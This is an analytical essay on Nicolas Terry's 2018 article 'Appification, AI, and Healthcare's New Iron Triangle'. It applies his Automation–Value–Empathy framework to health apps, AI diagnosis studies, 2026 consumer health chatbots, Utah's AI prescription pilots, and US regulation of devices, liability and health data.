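# Nicolas Terry's "Appification, AI, and Healthcare's New Iron Triangle" (2018)

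## Why Terry set a second triangle beside access, quality and cost

*Appification, AI, and Healthcare's New Iron Triangle* (2018) is a law review article by Nicolas Terry about the policy problems that health apps, robots and artificial intelligence raise. Terry was then a professor of law at Indiana University and executive director of its Hall Center for Law and Health. His research is on the intersection of medicine, law and information technology, and he had already published on health privacy, big data and fragmented care.

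The article grew out of the Stuart Rome Lecture, which Terry gave at the University of Maryland's law school on 6 April 2017. Indiana University McKinney School of Law's *Professor Terry Talks Next Generation Healthcare Technology Policy* (2017) gives the lecture's title as "Appification to AI and Healthcare's New Iron Triangle". "Appification" means breaking a complex service into simple, single-purpose pieces that a user can reach directly, as apps do with software. The *Journal of Health Care Law and Policy* published the article in volume 20, starting on page 117.

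Terry begins by objecting that policymakers treat questions about health technology as choices between two things, such as data protection and effective clinical care. He thought the coming technologies were too complicated for that, so he built on the triangle of access, quality and cost, which health policy already used to think about hard choices.

### Kissick's iron triangle

William Kissick set out the original triangle in his 1994 book *Medicine's Dilemmas*. Its corners are access to care, quality of care and cost containment, and Kissick held that every society faces tension among them. In this model, improving one worsens at least one of the others, and higher spending counts as a loss in cost containment.

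Terry illustrates the model with the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. The act widened access by expanding Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and subsidising private policies sold through new exchanges. Despite the law's name, Terry writes, it did little about cost. Its boldest attempt was to approve accountable care organisations, networks of doctors and hospitals that share financial and medical responsibility for their patients, but these were still unproven when he wrote. He also criticised the Republican plans of 2017 to repeal or replace the act. Republicans promised better care, cheaper insurance and lower total spending all at once, but he expected the plans to hold costs steady by pricing poor people out.

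The broad figures fit his reading. *Testing Kissick's Iron Triangle* (Beauvais, Kruse and colleagues, 2021) notes that when Kissick wrote, some 40 million Americans had no insurance and healthcare took 14 percent of national output. By 2018, 27.9 million people under 65 were uninsured, but healthcare's share of output had risen sharply. Other countries have had similar trouble. *Global Advances in Value-Based Payment and Their Implications for Global Health Management* quotes an earlier comparative study, which concluded that reforms had made care more available but attempts to curb costs had failed.

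Beauvais and colleagues also ran what they believe was the first statistical test of the model. They applied structural equation modelling, a method that infers unobserved quantities such as "quality" from several measured ones and estimates how they move together, to 2018 data on 2,766 US hospitals. Quality and access both rose with cost, and access rose with quality. They read this as full support for Kissick. If they are right, access and quality improve together, and the constraint comes from cost. This is compatible with Kissick's wording, but it means that each of the two trades off against cost and not against the other.

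The support is weaker than they suggest, though. One year of data cannot show what caused what. The estimated effect of access on cost is 0.0002 on a standardised scale, which is close to zero. The number of beds and the occupancy rate, which the team chose as signs of greater access, have negative weights in the fitted model. Kissick's triangle is accepted more because of long experience of failed reforms than because of this test, and researchers still use it as a working framework, as in the review *Home Healthcare in South Korea*.

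### Automation, Value and Empathy

Terry keeps the old triangle of access, quality and cost. He says medical apps fit it well enough, since they increase access and keep costs down, while the doubts about them concern quality. But he argues that the next few decades will bring problems that these three categories do not adequately capture. He proposes an additional triangle for those problems, to serve as "both an analytical lens and a sorting mechanism".

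Because nobody could overcome Kissick's trade-offs between access, quality and cost, reformers kept looking for a simple solution. Terry's examples include accountable care organisations, new Medicare payment formulas and waivers that let states experiment. Information technology had solved very complex problems in other industries, so it looked like a realistic next candidate. Terry uses the second triangle to ask what else changes when a health system turns to information technology.

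The second triangle's first point, Automation, covers data technologies: apps, wearables, connected devices, data analytics, robots and AI. Terry also uses the word for the policy push behind them, which he traces back at least forty years. He cites HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, which also pushed the industry into electronic transactions.

Value is the broadest point of the second triangle. It covers quality, safety, data protection and cost-effectiveness, which Terry links in a formula that divides quality and outcomes by cost. He uses "data protection" to mean that health data must be safe from breaches, up to date and checked against medical evidence.

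Terry says empathy was the hardest of the three to define. It stands for what current and future patients value most in healthcare: compassion, responsiveness, patient-centredness, equity and trust. It also includes part of what ethicists call autonomy, so it overlaps with the rules on consent and data protection that fall under Value.

Much of this rearranges an existing list. The Institute of Medicine, an influential US advisory body, had divided quality into six domains: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, patient-centredness, safety and timeliness. Terry moves equity and patient-centredness from quality to Empathy, replaces effectiveness and efficiency with cost-effectiveness, and adds data protection.

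The regrouping changes what an analyst will notice. The Institute's list counts both safety and equity as quality, so a summary verdict on "quality" could hide that a hospital had become safer but less fair. Terry puts equity under Empathy, a separate corner from safety, where the loss would be visible. Cost, which had its own corner in Kissick's model, is only one part of Value. Access has no corner. Equity covers part of it, and for the rest Terry returns to Kissick's model, as when he suggests that software able to "see" a million patients at once could have a substantial effect on access. An analyst who used only the new triangle would lose track of who can get care.

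The corners need not always conflict. Terry imagines a program that schedules hospital appointments, offering each patient the most convenient time based on where she travels from and how, whether she tends to arrive early or late, and when she has dialysis. Here Automation supports Empathy, but the patient loses some data protection, which falls under Value.

### The subsidy for electronic health records

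Terry's best example is the programme to promote electronic health records, which was already well under way when he wrote. Policymakers had long argued that electronic records would make care better and cheaper, but market failures and poor products held adoption back. In 2009 Congress introduced financial incentives through the HITECH Act. According to Califf, in *Chapter 7 · Agentic AI · Healthcare · The Future of Medicine*, hospitals and doctors who adopted certified records and demonstrated "meaningful use" of them received extra Medicare and Medicaid payments, those who had not adopted them by 2015 faced penalties, and the government committed $27 billion.

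The forecast for that programme is favourable under Kissick's triangle. Quality and safety should rise. Costs should also rise at first, because of the subsidies and providers' own spending, and then decline.

The computer then became what Terry calls "an interpersonal wedge" between doctor and patient. The screen dominated the examination room, and the patient became secondary. He borrows the physician Abraham Verghese's word "iPatient" for the virtual record that absorbs the staff's attention while the real patient in the bed feels neglected. The industry's remedy was to bring in scribes, who type while the doctor examines the patient.

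According to Terry, an analyst could anticipate this harm with the new triangle but not the old one, because only the new one sets Automation against Empathy. But he also reports that the records had ineffective interfaces, caused lapses in quality and safety, and were not cost-effective. The optimistic forecast therefore also failed on Kissick's criteria of quality and cost, and an analyst could have learned a good deal from that failure without a second triangle. Terry relies on Verghese's observation as evidence of the wedge and does not measure how patients fared.

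The complaint has persisted. Terry adds in a follow-up article, *Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots* (2019), that the new records shifted administrative work onto physicians. In testimony to a US House committee, citing research from 2026, Talbert still lists documentation and record-system workflows among clinicians' main sources of stress, along with staffing shortages and insurance tasks. A developer of medical software concedes in the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Why the SaaS-to-SaS Shift in Healthcare Starts with Physicians* (2026) that too much of the industry's output serves billing, compliance and documentation and too little helps doctors engage with patients, though this is one person's opinion. This evidence all concerns clinicians' working days, so it makes the wedge plausible but doesn't show how much patients lose by it.

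### Terry's objections to his own triangle

Terry grants that there are "less pretentious" ways to organise the material, and he raises two difficulties himself.

Terry considers two alternatives to a second triangle. If the old triangle lacks only empathy, empathy could be added as a fourth corner or, more simply, "quality" could be read broadly enough to include it. The broader reading would take little stretching, since the Institute of Medicine already counted patient-centredness and equity as quality. Terry finds both options attractive but rejects them because neither reframes the debate or accounts for how Automation is about to upset the whole conception of healthcare.

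This reply is about emphasis and doesn't identify a problem that the square would misclassify. The analysis of the health-record case would be much the same with Empathy as a fourth corner. The square has no place for the technology itself, but it is arguable whether technology belongs on the diagram. Access, quality and low cost are things people want from a health system, while automation is a means of getting them. Terry partly addresses this objection by using "automation" in a partly "normative" sense, as the name of something policymakers have spent decades trying to increase. In that sense, automation does act as a goal, and pursuing it can crowd out other goals.

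Terry also worries about whether every pair in the triangle conflicts. Automation clearly conflicts with Empathy, and it conflicts with Value when a device is unsafe. The conflict between Value and Empathy is weaker, because safety seldom conflicts with compassion. Terry answers that judging a treatment by its cost-effectiveness, or how much health it buys for its price, can go against what a particular patient wants or needs. He describes this as a tension between Value and "(patient) values".

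The answer works, but it makes one side of the triangle depend largely on one component of Value. Elsewhere, though, Terry expects Value and Empathy to go "hand-in-hand" as grounds for suspicion of the machine when an AI system makes a diagnosis and the data seem to settle a person's fate. In that case the triangle has only two sides, technology and everything people fear it will damage, which is close to the kind of binary he set out to replace.

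### The Triple Aim, and a triangle that is not iron

In 2008 Donald Berwick and colleagues had already proposed an alternative to Kissick's model, the Triple Aim, whose goals are to improve the individual's experience of care and the health of the population and to reduce the cost per head. Terry sees a parallel with his own triangle, which he says arose from automation just as the Triple Aim arose from a shift of attention from individual treatment to population health.

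Berwick's three aims involve trade-offs too. An effective new drug may improve care for individuals but raise the cost per head. Cutting useless tests can both lower costs and improve outcomes, while good preventive care may take years to do either. Terry quotes the legal scholar William Sage as saying that Kissick's goals are in eternal competition, while Berwick's can all be realised at once. Terry hopes people will one day say that Automation, Value and Empathy can also be realised together.

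That hope explains why Terry denies that his triangle is immutable. Kissick's is called "iron" because no policymaker has overcome its trade-offs, whether in Britain's tax-funded system or in the mixed public and private system of the United States. Terry calls his own a "conceit", meaning an extended figure of speech, and uses it to focus discussion on questions that are hard to separate. He expects its points to reinforce each other more often than Kissick's do, and thinks it may take a decade or two to learn which tensions will ease. He also says the new triangle will not last as long as the old one.

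Terry's modesty is candid, but it weakens his model. A reform that improved access and quality while containing cost would count against Kissick's model. No result would count against Terry's, because it allows any two corners to be in tension or in harmony. Policymakers can use it to decide what to examine, but not to predict what they will find.

Few scholars seem to have adopted or criticised the new triangle. Beauvais and colleagues cite the article, apparently among works that question Kissick's model because automation may disrupt it, although Terry calls that model unbeatable. In a prize-winning student essay, *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, Rediger (2026) examines how AI affects the trade-offs in healthcare, which is the question closest to Terry's. Rediger frames it with the Iron Triangle and the Triple Aim, and argues that AI can help a system pursue several goals at once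 by cutting administrative waste and the cost of coordinating care.

Terry arranged the material differently in his 2019 article, which lists quality and safety, cost-effectiveness, data protection, empathy and health equity as separate imperatives for regulators. Equity now has its own heading, beside discrimination and transparency.

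## Automation, from single-purpose apps to machine diagnosis

Terry applies his triangle to health apps, which were already common when he wrote, and to diagnosis by AI, which he expected to follow. He treats them as stages of one process, in which parts of healthcare separate from the rest and become simple enough for patients to handle alone, and later for machines to take over.

### From the command line to the walk-in clinic

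Terry explains appification through the history of computer interfaces. MS-DOS users typed commands and had to know something about how the machine worked. Windows and the Mac hid most of that behind icons and menus, though users still had to choose among a program's many functions and decide where to save files. A phone app hides even more. Touching its icon opens a program that usually does one or a few things, and the user never sees the file system.

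Terry sees healthcare going the same way. In the traditional system, a patient with a sore throat makes an appointment at a large institution, travels there, waits to see each of several clinicians, and takes the prescription to a pharmacy somewhere else. At a conveniently located walk-in clinic, staff can diagnose strep throat and prescribe for it in one visit. In Terry's metaphor, the patient "clicks" on the clinic. Pregnancy tests and diabetes monitoring kits go further because people use them without seeing a professional. So do apps that track blood pressure, sleep or fertility. Terry thinks much of this was an attempt to satisfy Kissick's triangle by improving access at the same or slightly lower cost with little loss of quality.

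The comparison leaves out the step of deciding which service is needed. Someone who wants a map knows which icon to touch, but a patient who "clicks" on the walk-in clinic has already made a small diagnosis, that the trouble is an ordinary sore throat. Splitting care into simple pieces makes each piece easier to use, but it leaves patients to choose the right one. Doctors used to make that choice for them, and machine diagnosis would have to replace the doctor's judgement.

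Terry borrows the legal scholars William Sage and Kelley McIlhattan's distinction between upstream care, which comes before a person becomes a patient, and downstream care, which comes after. Sage and McIlhattan observe that American healthcare spends most of its resources downstream. The most impressive apps of 2017 were also downstream, monitoring people at home whose chronic conditions a doctor had already diagnosed. Upstream, Terry found that fitness trackers were mostly poor at measuring vital signs, and he reports the suspicion that health apps were this generation's snake oil. He expected upstream apps to improve rapidly once AI could analyse the data they collected.

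### Four properties of the new technologies

Terry finds four properties that apps, connected devices, robots and AI have in common.

An automated system can serve many patients at once. Economists call such goods "nonrival", because one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Terry writes that Marcus Welby, a television doctor, probably saw eight patients a day, while the algorithms in a data centre have no such limit. He concedes that this is a simplification, since some clinic equipment and staff can still serve only one person at a time.

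Pooled records could also show how the health of a whole community is changing, though Terry notes that the benefit depends on how much policymakers care about prevention.

Electronic records disrupted little because they belonged to hospitals and doctors. The newer technologies move the work outside the healthcare system. Patients, household sensors and data brokers collect the data, and technology companies store and process it. Terry imagines patients becoming like cars whose computers report a fault. Algorithms would then determine which services to offer based on the patient's condition, cost-effectiveness and insurance status. He asks whether hospitals and doctors will become customers of the data companies, or even their subsidiaries.

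Finally, the product improves with use. A system that gathers more data can also measure its own performance and adjust what its phones and sensors collect, so Terry expected AI analysis to become more accurate at a rate unknown in conventional medical research. This is the least certain of the four properties, because more data will improve a diagnostic system only if someone finds out what was wrong with the patient and feeds the answer back. An app can't get that correction from a user who never returns.

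### How much work machines could do

Terry writes that, according to a 2016 White House report, automation could eliminate 47 percent of American jobs, mostly lower-skilled ones. The report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, gives a range of 9 to 47 percent of jobs threatened over the next decade or two, and Terry quotes only the upper figure. Researchers at Oxford reached that figure by rating whole occupations, while the lower one comes from a study for the OECD that looked at the separate tasks within each job and found many of them hard to automate.

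Terry also uses a 2017 study by the consultancy McKinsey, which likewise analyzes jobs task by task. McKinsey scored work activities against 18 capabilities, such as sensory perception and language processing. It estimated that machines could fully take over fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but could do at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. Collecting and processing data were among the most automatable activities, while the machines of the time scored low on sensing emotions and displaying empathy. Healthcare as a whole had relatively low potential for automation. These estimates cover what was technically possible, not how many people will lose their jobs.

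The McKinsey figures suit Terry's approach, because he was looking for particular tasks that AI might take over and did not expect it to replace whole professions soon. He also gives examples of how much faster AI can be. Watson, an AI system that IBM sold for medical use, could interpret a patient's whole genome in 10 minutes, compared with 160 hours for human analysts. Newly cleared heart-imaging software took 15 seconds on a case that took a person half an hour.

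### Why diagnosis would go first

Diagnosis seemed to Terry well suited to machines because so much of it is gathering data and comparing them with existing medical knowledge. He quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who argued that most doctors could not digest the latest 5,000 research articles on heart disease or remember the more than 10,000 human diseases.

Improving diagnosis was also an important policy goal. The Institute of Medicine reported in 2015 that diagnostic errors affect 5 percent of American adult outpatients a year and account for 6 to 17 percent of adverse events in hospitals. They also account for 28.6 percent of paid malpractice claims and 35.2 percent of the money paid. Terry gives the example of a patient who had an MRI scan of the lower spine at ten different centres within three weeks. The centres disagreed markedly, with a miss rate of 43.6 percent.

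The spine figure comes from one patient, so it shows how much readings can differ but not how often they do. The other figures show that diagnosis needs improving, but not whether AI would improve it, because none of them compares doctors with a machine on the same cases. Terry cites a US government agency's view that computerised decision support, which was already on sale, had not yet been proven to make diagnosis more accurate overall. He expected systems that find patterns in data to replace these older programs, which follow rules written by experts.

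Terry thought AI was unlikely to take over all of healthcare within two or three decades (by about 2038 to 2048), but he thought it "far more probable" that AI would have primary responsibility for at least some medical tasks by then. He was less sure how this would happen. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had argued for a partnership between humans and machines, because a machine that covers every possible case is far harder to build than one for common conditions. Terry found this partnership attractive but asked whether it would be only an interim step toward machine diagnosis of most conditions.

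Terry's examples have aged badly. He cited doctors in Tokyo who said Watson had identified a rare leukaemia that the treating team had missed, and Babylon Health, a British start-up testing a chatbot to sort patients by urgency. IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm in 2022. Babylon collapsed in 2023, when its American companies filed for bankruptcy and administrators sold its British business. Terry also says that Google already had a patent for automated diagnosis, but his footnote cites one filed in 1984, before Google existed. But companies can fail for reasons unrelated to the ideas they sell, and later systems have a much stronger record.

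### Doctors, machines and doctors with machines

The newer systems are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM that Google had adapted for diagnosis. They used 302 difficult cases from published reports. Twenty clinicians listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists using either search engines and standard references or those plus the model. The right answer was among the top ten diagnoses in 59.1 percent of cases for the model alone, 51.7 percent for clinicians with the model, 44.4 percent for clinicians with only search and references, and 33.6 percent for unaided clinicians.

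The model helped the doctors, but they still did worse than the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies with a similar result. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with an LLM only marginally outperformed physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than either group. Clinicians often struggle to judge when to accept a machine's recommendation, a problem Terry anticipated when he warned that a physician might disregard an AI diagnosis.

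If that pattern holds in clinics, keeping a doctor in charge of the final answer makes diagnosis less accurate, and Terry was right to suspect that the partnership might be temporary. But in a published case report, somebody has already questioned the patient, decided which details matter and written them down. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap", and argues that a high score on ready-made cases is weak evidence that a model can cope with a patient who has not yet worked out what to say. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history alone matched the one finally accepted in 66 cases.

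An AI system can take a patient's history under favourable conditions. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues compared Google's model with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and consulted by text message, without knowing whether they were writing to a doctor or the model. The model diagnosed more accurately than the doctors. However, the doctors were not used to consulting by text and could not see or examine the patients, and the actors had learned their cases beforehand.

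### When the patient has to describe the problem

Bean and colleagues removed those advantages. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home must decide whether and how to get medical help. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The team then recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

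When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. They chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

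Much of the loss happened before the models answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of all conversations. Users then had trouble recognising the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

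The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models correctly advised one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

The experiment is limited because its participants were reading about an illness they did not have. A person with a real headache can say more about it and has more reason to keep asking. The three models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. Still, the result fits a guess in the White House report that Terry quotes: even if AI got better at detecting disease, it would take a human to "understand and translate patients' symptoms". Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, which bears on how companies test their products.

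### The health assistants of 2026

Millions of people consult chatbots about their health. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports a January 2026 US survey in which 84 percent of people who used AI for health information used OpenAI's ChatGPT and 49 percent used Google's Gemini. Both companies now offer a dedicated health product.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It opened the feature to all adult users in the United States on 23 July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health, which stores fitness and health data on the iPhone, and then ask ChatGPT to compare a new lab result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since their last appointment. According to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*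 (2026), the feature still worked only in the United States in mid-November, and only on the web, iPhone and iPad; OpenAI had promised Mac and Android versions but given no dates. By OpenAI's own count, the number of people asking ChatGPT health questions each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

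Google's product is closer to the fitness apps Terry knew. Its Health Coach, built on Gemini, left preview in May 2026 and costs $9.99 a month. It is available globally, at first to owners of certain Fitbit and Pixel watches. Google describes it as a fitness coach, sleep expert and wellness adviser. American users can add their medical records.

OpenAI's experience runs counter to appification. The company first built a separate space for health, much like a single-purpose app, but more than 70 percent of its testers' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Someone planning meals, for example, would want the chatbot to take a food allergy into account. So OpenAI let the chatbot draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Like an app, a general chatbot hides complexity, but it has no single purpose. Users no longer need to pick the right tool, but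 they do have to describe the problem, which many of Bean's participants struggled to do.

The product is also relevant to two of Terry's four properties. He expected use to improve these systems, but OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that use them. It relies instead on hundreds of physicians, who help write realistic scenarios and the standards for scoring the answers. The work has also not moved entirely outside the healthcare system, because OpenAI sells a separate version to healthcare organisations. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) introduces agents that operate the organisations' own software.

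OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for missing context and recognising when someone needs urgent care, which would address two of the failures that Bean and colleagues saw. But the company cites tests built on physicians' scenarios, and in Bean's experiment, good scores on tests without real patients were a poor guide to how the models performed with real people.

In a trial published by Google, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 US adults prepare for a doctor's appointment in the Google Health app. Some used a chatbot that followed a structured workflow, and others used the same underlying model with minimal instructions. Clinicians who did not know which version they were judging preferred the structured one, and so did the participants. That suggests a chatbot can make up for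 some of what users leave out if its designers give it a procedure to follow. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that either version is better than preparing alone. Preparing for an appointment is also much easier than deciding whether to make one. Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports a study in *Nature* in which Google's health agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17 percent of its summaries.

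OpenAI says that its health feature supports professional care rather than replacing it, and at its announcement the tool explicitly did not make diagnoses. Officially, then, it does not have the primary responsibility that Terry forecast. In *When the Front Door Is an Algorithm*, Lutes and Hughes doubt that such disclaimers settle what role the tools play. People ask them whether they can treat a symptom at home or stop taking a statin, and often no doctor sees the question. The two lawyers conclude that consumer chatbots increasingly work as informal triage, even when their makers claim otherwise.

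## Value and the regulation of health technology in the United States

In the United States, a health product's official purpose strongly affects which rules apply to it. Terry discusses those rules under Value. He wants health systems to adopt a technology only if it provides Value, not merely because it is available.

### What the formula adds up

Terry borrows a well-known formula:

Value = (Quality + Outcomes) / Cost

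Nobody can calculate the formula as written, because it adds quality to outcomes without supplying a common scale. Quality might mean a rate of medication errors, and an outcome might be the number of patients who survive five years. The formula also risks counting the same thing twice, since most people would regard better survival as a sign of quality.

Terry counts both data protection and safety as Value, and a single total can also hide conflicts between them. In one of his examples, a monitor went black during a heart procedure in 2016 because its computer had started scanning for malicious software. The scan protected data but endangered the patient, whom staff had to sedate while they restarted the machine.

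For health outcomes, the usual common scale is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. It counts a year in full health as 1, death as 0 and a year in poorer health as something in between. Here is an invented example, in which a monitoring app makes patients healthier but doesn't lengthen their lives:

| | Cost per patient | Years lived | Health weight | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | $20,000 | 10 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
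| Usual care plus app | $32,000 | 10 | 0.74 | 7.4 |

The app costs an extra $12,000 and yields an extra 0.4 QALYs, so each extra QALY costs $30,000. A health system can compare that price with what it pays for a QALY elsewhere.

Dividing each row's QALYs by its cost, as the formula suggests, gives 0.35 QALYs per $1,000 for usual care and 0.23 for care with the app. By that measure the app lowers Value, even if $30,000 is a good price for a year of healthy life. Yet Terry cites a statement by American heart specialists that analysts must judge value by the increment over the alternatives. His formula therefore works better as a slogan for cost-effectiveness analysis than as a method. QALYs also do not measure everything he includes in Value, though he mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone to build privacy into the calculation.

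Terry prefers cost-effectiveness analysis but would accept, as a minimum, comparative effectiveness research, which tests whether a treatment works better than the alternatives. He notes that American courts already reason similarly. Juries in product liability cases compare the manufacturer's design with a safer one that the injured person proposes. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a court held eye doctors liable for omitting a simple pressure test that might have saved a patient's sight, even though their profession didn't routinely give it. Regulators make such comparisons less often, and Terry describes three ways they fail to secure Value.

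### Sedasys and the power of the professions

The first failure is what Terry calls the professional distribution stack, the laws and practices that make patients go through a licensed professional to get a product or service. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, but it decides whether people need a prescription for a device or can buy it over the counter, and it tends to require a prescription for devices that do what doctors do. Terry argues that such rules can remain after they stop serving their purpose, and that professions then use them to protect their incomes.

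His main example is Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. The FDA rejected it in 2010 but approved it in 2013. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which had campaigned against the machine, published guidelines for its use in 2014 but did not endorse it. Terry writes that the machine was dramatically cheaper than an anaesthesiologist, yet only four hospitals used it, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016.

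Anaesthesiologists clearly opposed Sedasys, but that doesn't prove their opposition caused it to fail. The FDA approved the machine only for minimal to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults, and required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. Doctors who had sicker patients or preferred deeper sedation still needed an anaesthesiologist. A hospital that had to keep an anaesthesia professional nearby would also save less than the difference in price. Where an insurer paid the anaesthesiologist's fee separately, the hospital could pay for the machine while the insurer kept the savings.

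These explanations can overlap with Terry's, because the society's campaign may have helped make the approval so narrow. Telling them apart would require evidence of why other hospitals turned the machine down. Terry has evidence only that poor sales followed the opposition, so his account is plausible but unproven.

Hearing aids are a better example of rules that outlived their purpose. When Terry wrote, American buyers generally had to go through a doctor or an audiologist, and he blamed that requirement for high prices and little innovation. Congress ordered a change in 2017, and since October 2022 adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss have been able to buy hearing aids without an examination or prescription. In 2024 the FDA authorised software that turns Apple earphones into hearing aids.

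### Must a doctor carry a red flag?

Terry feared that regulators would treat AI diagnosis the way Britain's nineteenth-century Locomotive Acts treated large road vehicles, which had to follow a man on foot carrying a red flag. He thought it would be unhelpful to make a doctor "carry a red flag" before every diagnostic machine, but he could imagine a more moderate system in which human clinicians mediate the machine's diagnoses.

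Terry considers the regulation of nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, as one model for regulating AI. Some states let them diagnose and treat patients without a doctor's involvement. Others require them to follow set protocols or have a doctor review samples of their work. A state could similarly choose how closely to supervise AI.

Utah is now trying something close to this. In January 2026 it launched a programme in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already issued. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind. The system cannot renew controlled drugs or change a treatment. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, patients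 pay $4, and a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that the system can act alone, and reviewers sample about 10 percent of its prescriptions.

About three months after Utah's AI prescription-renewal system launched, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, although headlines had announced that the AI was renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but this early record mainly covers a system in which a human checked every decision. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

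Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reports that the launch surprised the state's medical licensing board, and that the state refused the board's request in April to halt the pilot over safety risks. The board may be right about the danger even if it is also protecting its own interests, as Terry's account of the professions would lead a reader to suspect. A critic in Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug that lowers it.

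How much that matters depends on ordinary care, where doctors may also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing records, and considers what information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. Terry wants regulators to make this kind of comparison.

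Utah has since gone further with a one-year pilot, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations, but that figure doesn't measure whether patients' skin improved. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment.

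Utah can waive only its own laws. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device under federal law, and whether it needed FDA review before launch. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the earlier renewal programme. The experiments therefore depend partly on federal restraint, which a later administration could end.

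### Who pays when the machine is wrong

Supervision also affects liability. Terry's 2019 article discusses *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a lawsuit over a human-operated surgical robot. The surgeon had long experience removing prostates by open surgery but had used the robot only twice, both times under supervision. The patient in his first unsupervised operation with the robot suffered injuries and later died. In 2017 Washington's supreme court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

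Terry expects AI to shift responsibility further from doctors to hospitals and developers. Hospitals have traditionally argued that they are not directly liable for the mistakes of independent doctors working on their premises. That defence is weaker if the hospital owns the system that made the mistake. A patient could also sue a hospital for failing to use a diagnostic algorithm, once such tools become part of reasonable care.

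Suing the developer raises other problems. American law usually defines a product as a tangible thing, so courts may disagree about whether software alone counts. FDA review can also affect who can sue. Federal law generally blocks state product liability claims over high-risk devices that have passed the agency's full approval process, but generally not over devices it cleared because they resembled an existing one.

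### Health data outside HIPAA

The second failure Terry identifies is weak data protection. HIPAA, the health privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Most health apps come from technology companies that are none of these. Legal protection therefore depends on which organisation holds the data, so two identical records can be protected differently.

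Terry illustrates this with a robot that a Boston hospital sent home with children recovering from surgery, so that staff could see and talk to them. HIPAA presumably applied to that robot, but it would not apply if a family bought the same robot from a shop, even though the robot could observe just as much. Likewise, when a patient downloads her hospital record into a consumer app, HIPAA usually does not cover that copy.

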